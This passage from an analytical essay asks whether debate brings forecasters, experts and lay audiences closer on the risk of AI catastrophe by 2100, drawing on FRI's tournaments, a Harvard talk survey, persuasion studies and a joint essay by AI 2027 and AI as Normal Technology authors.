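| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 16 | 3 | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 24 | 1 | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 8 | 2 | −4 points |

In the Harvard audience, how much people knew beforehand predicted who would change their estimate, but their first estimate didn't. This bears on the suspicion that FRI got its 2023 result by recruiting people with extreme estimates. If the Harvard pattern holds more widely, the participants' familiarity with the arguments may have mattered more. The concerned camp included people who worked on AI risk, and the skeptics had already spent months in the tournament. But the Harvard result can't settle this, because most of the audience started at 40% or higher,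 so hardly anyone there can have resembled a skeptic who says 0.1%.

The finding about experts is weaker than it looks in the table. Only ten people classified themselves as experts. If 22% of experts would normally raise their estimates, the same share as among people who had heard a great deal, a group of ten would still include nobody who did so about one time in twelve. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could engage better with some of the counterarguments, such as the idea that language models might understand human values because they learn from human writing. That is plausible, but only two experts changed their answers. The researchers also asked about prior knowledge only after the event, when people impressed by the talk might have felt that they had known very little before it.

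### Changing minds without agreeing

Newcomers and experts arrived at the Harvard event with similar estimates. On average, newcomers then raised theirs by 12 points and experts lowered theirs by 4, leaving a gap of roughly 16 points. An organiser who had compared newcomers with experts would have reported that the event drove the two groups apart. So even if other people are easier to persuade than FRI's participants, a debate might not bring them to the same answer.

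The direction of the change also depends on who is speaking. Kestin raised objections, but Soares gave the opening talk and then answered them, so the audience mostly heard one side, from someone who had written a book about it. One test would be to have an equally fluent skeptic address a similar audience. If newcomers then lowered their estimates by 12 points, that would show that they tend to believe whichever expert they hear first. If they hardly moved, the case for concern would look more persuasive than the case against it.

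Newcomers' confidence also rose, by 0.8 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. Kestin and Soares take the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. It may also mean that an hour with one advocate can make a person without a settled view harder to persuade later.

There was no control group, but news is unlikely to explain a change within about an hour. Social pressure is a more likely explanation. People who have just listened to a warning about extinction may feel they should report a higher number, even anonymously. Nobody asked them again a month later. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the average increase for everyone who took that survey would be 4.4 points instead of 6.4.

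The audience had also chosen to attend an evening talk about a book with an alarming title. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. About 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement in a 2024 survey, as did 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll. The newcomers in the audience knew little about the arguments, but they were probably more receptive to them than most people who know as little.

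### Conversations that weaken false beliefs

Psychologists have found larger changes in beliefs such as conspiracy theories. In *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed or, failing that, another belief that most experts would reject. Each person rated their confidence from 0 to 100, had a two-round conversation with GPT-4o, which tried to argue them out of the belief, and then rated their confidence again. Confidence fell by about 10 points for conspiracy theories and 5 points for the other beliefs. Telling people they were talking to an expert rather than an AI made no clear difference, so the facts seem to have mattered more than their source.

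The 955 people in the analysis were also a selected group. The researchers recruited 8,274 people through an online panel. Of these, 1,997 finished, and the researchers then excluded many of them, including anyone whose starting confidence was below 50. Everyone got a conversation that argued against their belief, so there was no untreated comparison group. Because the researchers selected people for high first ratings and then used those ratings as the baseline, regression to the mean could account for a little of the fall. In an earlier experiment, three of the same researchers found that such conversations reduce belief in conspiracy theories and that the reduction lasts.

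AI risk differs from a conspiracy theory in ways that should make agreement harder. A conspiracy theory is usually about something that has already happened, so there may be records, physical evidence or testimony that contradict it. That kind of evidence can't refute someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%, or someone who puts it at 0.1%. The conversation with the model also had only one side to persuade, whereas FRI's camps were trying to persuade each other.

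Even so, most of the believers kept their belief. Their confidence fell 10 points, from about 85 to about 75 out of 100, a drop of about 12%.

*On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* comes closer to FRI's format, because people debated an opponent. It compares debates between two humans with debates between a human and GPT-4. In some debates of each kind, the opponent had personal information about the person they were trying to persuade. When GPT-4 had this information, the odds that people moved toward its position were 81% higher than in debates between humans without it. When GPT-4 didn't have it, the odds were 22% higher, a difference that could be due to chance. Humans who had the information did no better than humans who didn't.

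This suggests that a more skilful persuader might have moved some of FRI's participants further. The participants had explained their reasoning at length, so their opponents knew a lot about what might persuade them but perhaps couldn't make much use of it. But everyone in the experiment debated somebody, so it compares how persuasive different opponents are. More persuasive opponents on both sides could also leave the two camps as far apart as before.

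### Did FRI's participants really move less?

It is tempting to conclude that ordinary people change their minds and FRI's participants don't. The table puts the changes on the same scale.

| People | Time | Change | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRI's skeptics, 2023 | 80 hours | 0.10% to 0.12% | 0.18 |
| FRI's concerned camp, 2023 | 31 hours | 25% to 20% | 0.29 |
| Whole Harvard audience | about 1 hour | 50.5% to 56.9% | 0.26 |
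| Harvard newcomers | about 1 hour | up 12 points from about 50% | about 0.5 |
| Conspiracy believers | two rounds of chat | about 85 to about 75 | about 0.6 |

The Harvard audience as a whole moved about as far as FRI's two camps, though the comparison is rough because the first two rows use medians, the others use averages, and a confidence rating isn't exactly a probability. Kestin and Soares could call their event a success because 29 people moved in one direction and only 6 in the other. FRI reported little convergence because its camps started 5.81 apart, and changes of 0.2 or 0.3 on each side left nearly all of that gap.

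The Harvard survey would not have detected the skeptics' change. None of the 11 skeptics ever gave an estimate above 3%, so all of them would have chosen "under 5%" both times. Someone could go from 0.1% to 4%, an increase of 3.7 in log-odds, and the survey would show no change.

Newcomers at Harvard changed their estimates more in an hour than either FRI camp did in two months, which suggests that most persuasion happens when people first encounter the arguments. FRI's participants may have done much of their updating before the 2023 exercise began, when nobody was measuring it.

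### Scientists with data to argue about

If people failed to converge because the question was about 2100, they should agree more easily on questions they can answer. Scientists in adversarial collaborations run experiments together, so their experience is a partial test of this. In the survey by Isch and colleagues, which drew replies from 13 of 18 projects, about 34% of the scientists reported changing their beliefs.

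The 34% may include scientists who didn't change their own minds, because the question asked whether "either of you" had shifted and a scientist could answer yes if only the other side had moved. If each side in a two-sided project had the same independent chance of changing its view, that chance would have to be only about 19% for at least one side to change in 34% of projects.

The scientists' accounts also favoured their own side. Those who reported a change said either that both sides had moved about equally or that their adversary had moved toward them. Five complained that their adversary hadn't moved far enough, given the new evidence, and nobody said that the results had supported the other side better. They can't all have been right. Scientists whose theories did well may have been more likely to reply, or people may judge evidence in their own favour even when they agreed in advance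 how to collect it. Isch and colleagues asked people to recall how their beliefs had changed instead of measuring the beliefs, so they couldn't tell these explanations apart. One respondent admitted that their own team should have measured the change but hadn't.

Perhaps the evidence didn't justify a bigger change. An arbiter of several collaborations had never seen anyone change their mind entirely, but said the results hadn't called for it, because they tended to show that both sides had exaggerated. Two theories in psychology can both be partly right, each in its own circumstances, and their supporters can accept that without giving up much. FRI's exercises leave less room for both camps to be right, because a catastrophe by 2100 will either happen or not.

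Scientists in the survey recommended choosing adversaries who are humble, curious and willing to learn. This would probably make a collaboration more pleasant and make it more likely that somebody changes their mind, but it would also make the participants less typical. Isch and colleagues add that the main champions of a doubtful theory may refuse to take part, and suggest recruiting their less prominent collaborators instead. In a debate about AI risk, that could mean inviting the doctoral students of well-known skeptics and doomsayers, because the students know the arguments but haven't staked their reputations on them.

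### A dispute in which the camps came closer

A recent dispute in psychology ended with more agreement. When people look at a set of faces, they tend to overestimate how many belong to an ethnic minority. Two groups of researchers disagreed about whether this error grows when the group is also a minority where the viewer lives. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience* (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two sides tested this together. Language models extracted the competing claims, identified the central disagreements and proposed experiments, which the researchers refined.

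The two experiments varied the ethnicity of the minority faces and of the viewers' communities. Suppose two people see the same display, in which a few of the faces belong to a group that is a small minority in the first person's town but the majority in the second person's. If the local population matters, the first person should overestimate the group's share by more. The results matched this prediction, and after seeing them, the two camps moved closer together in their confidence in the key hypotheses.

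Tetlock worked on both this project and FRI's exercises, so it seems unlikely that the camps in FRI's exercises stayed apart because the organisers didn't know how to bring opponents together. The language models may have helped by separating the real disagreement from differences in wording, but no comparison group worked without them. The project is also a single case, on a narrow question, among scientists who were willing to settle it by experiment.

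A calculation shows why shared data can bring scientists' views closer together but fail to do so for camps like FRI's. Suppose one group of psychologists gives a hypothesis a 20% chance of being true and another gives it 80%. They run an experiment and get a result that both consider 50 times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Each group multiplies its odds by 50.

| Starting estimates | After evidence with a ratio of 50 to 1 | Gap before | Gap after |
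|---|---|---|---|
| Psychologists, 20% and 80% | 92.6% and 99.5% | 60 points | 7 points |
| FRI's camps, 0.1% and 25% | 4.8% and 94.3% | 25 points | 90 points |

The psychologists now practically agree, whereas FRI's camps would be further apart in percentage points than ever. A good laboratory experiment can provide strong evidence about a narrow claim within months. To bring the skeptics above 90%, the evidence would have to be about 10,000 times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't. It's hard to imagine anything short of the start of the catastrophe providing evidence that strong about what will happen by 2100.

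On this subject, FRI's participants had no experiment to run, and they started so far apart that even a very informative one might not have produced agreement. Recruiting different people with the same starting estimates would not remove either obstacle. But people who started at 2% and 10% would need much less evidence to reach similar conclusions.

### Would the answer be different now?

Both of FRI's exercises had ended by June 2023. Since then, AI has reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters predicted in 2021, according to Kestin and Soares. Someone who doubted in 2022 that AI would improve quickly has had good reasons to reconsider.

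The best way to find out would be to ask the same people again. In its summary of the tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) said it planned further rounds and wanted to open the questions to more forecasters. It has since checked the participants' accuracy on the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, but it doesn't seem to have published new estimates of extinction risk from the same people. The few participants it contacted in May 2023 mostly kept their old figures, but this was only seven months after the tournament ended. In FRI's 2026 panel, experts and superforecasters gave similar dates for AGI, but the panel is a different group and the AGI question doesn't cover danger.

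FRI could separate the effects of time and debate fairly easily by asking both camps the question again in its original wording, since everyone who took part is presumably still on its contact list. If skeptics who said 0.1% in 2023 now said 2%, three years of events would have moved them by 3.0 in log-odds, more than 16 times as far as eight weeks of argument did. If they still said 0.1%, it would be harder to believe that they had only been waiting for evidence.

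Other recent studies have recruited more people but were designed for different purposes. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts rate something over several rounds and can reconsider between them. Its 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and wrote comments explaining their ratings in the second and third rounds. The researchers chose a five-year horizon after testing the survey on six people, so some of the experts' worries can be checked against events. However, the study doesn't have two opposing camps debate each other, and its ratings of how serious the risks are can't replace repeated estimates of the chance of extinction by 2100.

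A new exercise would also recruit from a population that knows more about the subject. At the Harvard talk, 73 of the 89 people said they had heard at least a moderate amount about AI risk, and only one had heard nothing. People who attend such a talk are better informed than most, but awareness is probably growing among the wider public too. If newcomers are easiest to persuade, and public argument leaves fewer of them each year, a debate held in 2026 might shift opinions less than the same debate would have in 2022.

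### Two opposing teams look for agreement

In 2025 some well-known opponents looked instead for what they agreed on. Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen had helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI begins to automate AI research and soon far exceeds human abilities. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity did. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) lists 11 points on which the two teams agree.

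The project grew out of a two-day workshop in July 2025, according to the account in Asterisk. At the workshop, Larsen, Kapoor and the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term predictions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised not to find any. Carlini then brought the group together and wrote a first draft, which the others rewrote until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

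Much of the agreement is about the next few years. Both teams thought that AI would probably beat human experts on most existing tests within a few years, but that in 2029 it might still fail at ordinary tasks such as booking a flight. Both thought that "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, faster and more cheaply, would probably not arrive before 2029. They also agreed that nobody should give today's AI control over critical systems, that independent auditors should examine the most advanced models, and that governments should watch for any company secretly using AI to improve AI very rapidly.

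The two teams still disagreed about the longer term. Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's 2033 and Lifland's 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expected humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. Some of the points the teams shared do not settle the main dispute. For example, both agreed that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if strong AGI arrived within the next decade. A person can accept both statements whether they think strong AGI is five years away or a long way off.

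This can't be counted as a case of opponents changing each other's minds, because nobody recorded their estimates before and after. The essay may have revealed agreement that already existed. The people involved had also chosen to work together and wanted to find things they could all sign. A researcher who considered the other side dishonest or reckless would not have joined.

The two teams had argued before, in at least three debates between individual members. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, called its biggest disagreement with the other side "paradigmatic", because it expects self-improving AI to overturn the other side's assumptions about what AI can't do. Kapoor and Narayanan's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, published a guide with a section on why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. These opponents had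 plenty of contact and goodwill, and were working in a later year than FRI's participants, but their central disagreement remained.

The workshop also repeated one of FRI's results with different people. FRI had found in 2023 that even its best cruxes for 2030 would do little to close the gap. Two years later, people FRI hadn't chosen spent two days looking for near-term disagreements and found none they felt strongly about. This makes it more likely that the difficulty comes from the subject. If both sides expect roughly the same things to happen over the next few years, what happens in that time can't show much about which side is right.

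The essay also suggests that the same two groups can look united or divided depending on the question they are asked. In 2022, FRI's groups disagreed about the chance of extinction, but both would have spent the largest share of extra money on AI. For an organiser who wants to help a government choose a policy, asking both sides what they would support might be more useful than asking them for a probability.

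### Which people does the finding cover?

The evidence is strongest for people who resemble those FRI recruited, and for questions that resemble the one it asked.

| Group | Evidence about whether debate brings them closer on AI catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters who start below 1% | Two exercises with little movement, though the second reused people from the first |
| Committed advocates of the case for concern | Eleven people in 2023, who moved slightly, partly because of outside events |
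| Experts willing to join a tournament for months | One exercise, with heavy dropout among the experts |
| Well-known public opponents | No measured debate; a joint essay left their long-term disagreement in place |
| People new to the subject | No debate between camps; one largely one-sided event moved them by about 12 points |
| AI researchers without a settled view | No direct evidence |
| Officials and company leaders | No direct evidence |

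The second study in *Risk Analysis* adds some support to the first two rows, because it again recruited experts and forecasters who already disagreed. The table doesn't support any claim about AI researchers in general. Few respondents to AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a particular interest in the social effects of advanced AI. Most researchers are therefore probably more like the people at Harvard who had heard a little or a moderate amount than like either of FRI's camps in 2023, except that they know far more about how AI works. Only a debate with such researchers could show whether that knowledge would make them as steady as the self-described experts, or whether they would shift their views like newcomers because the arguments about catastrophe are new to them.
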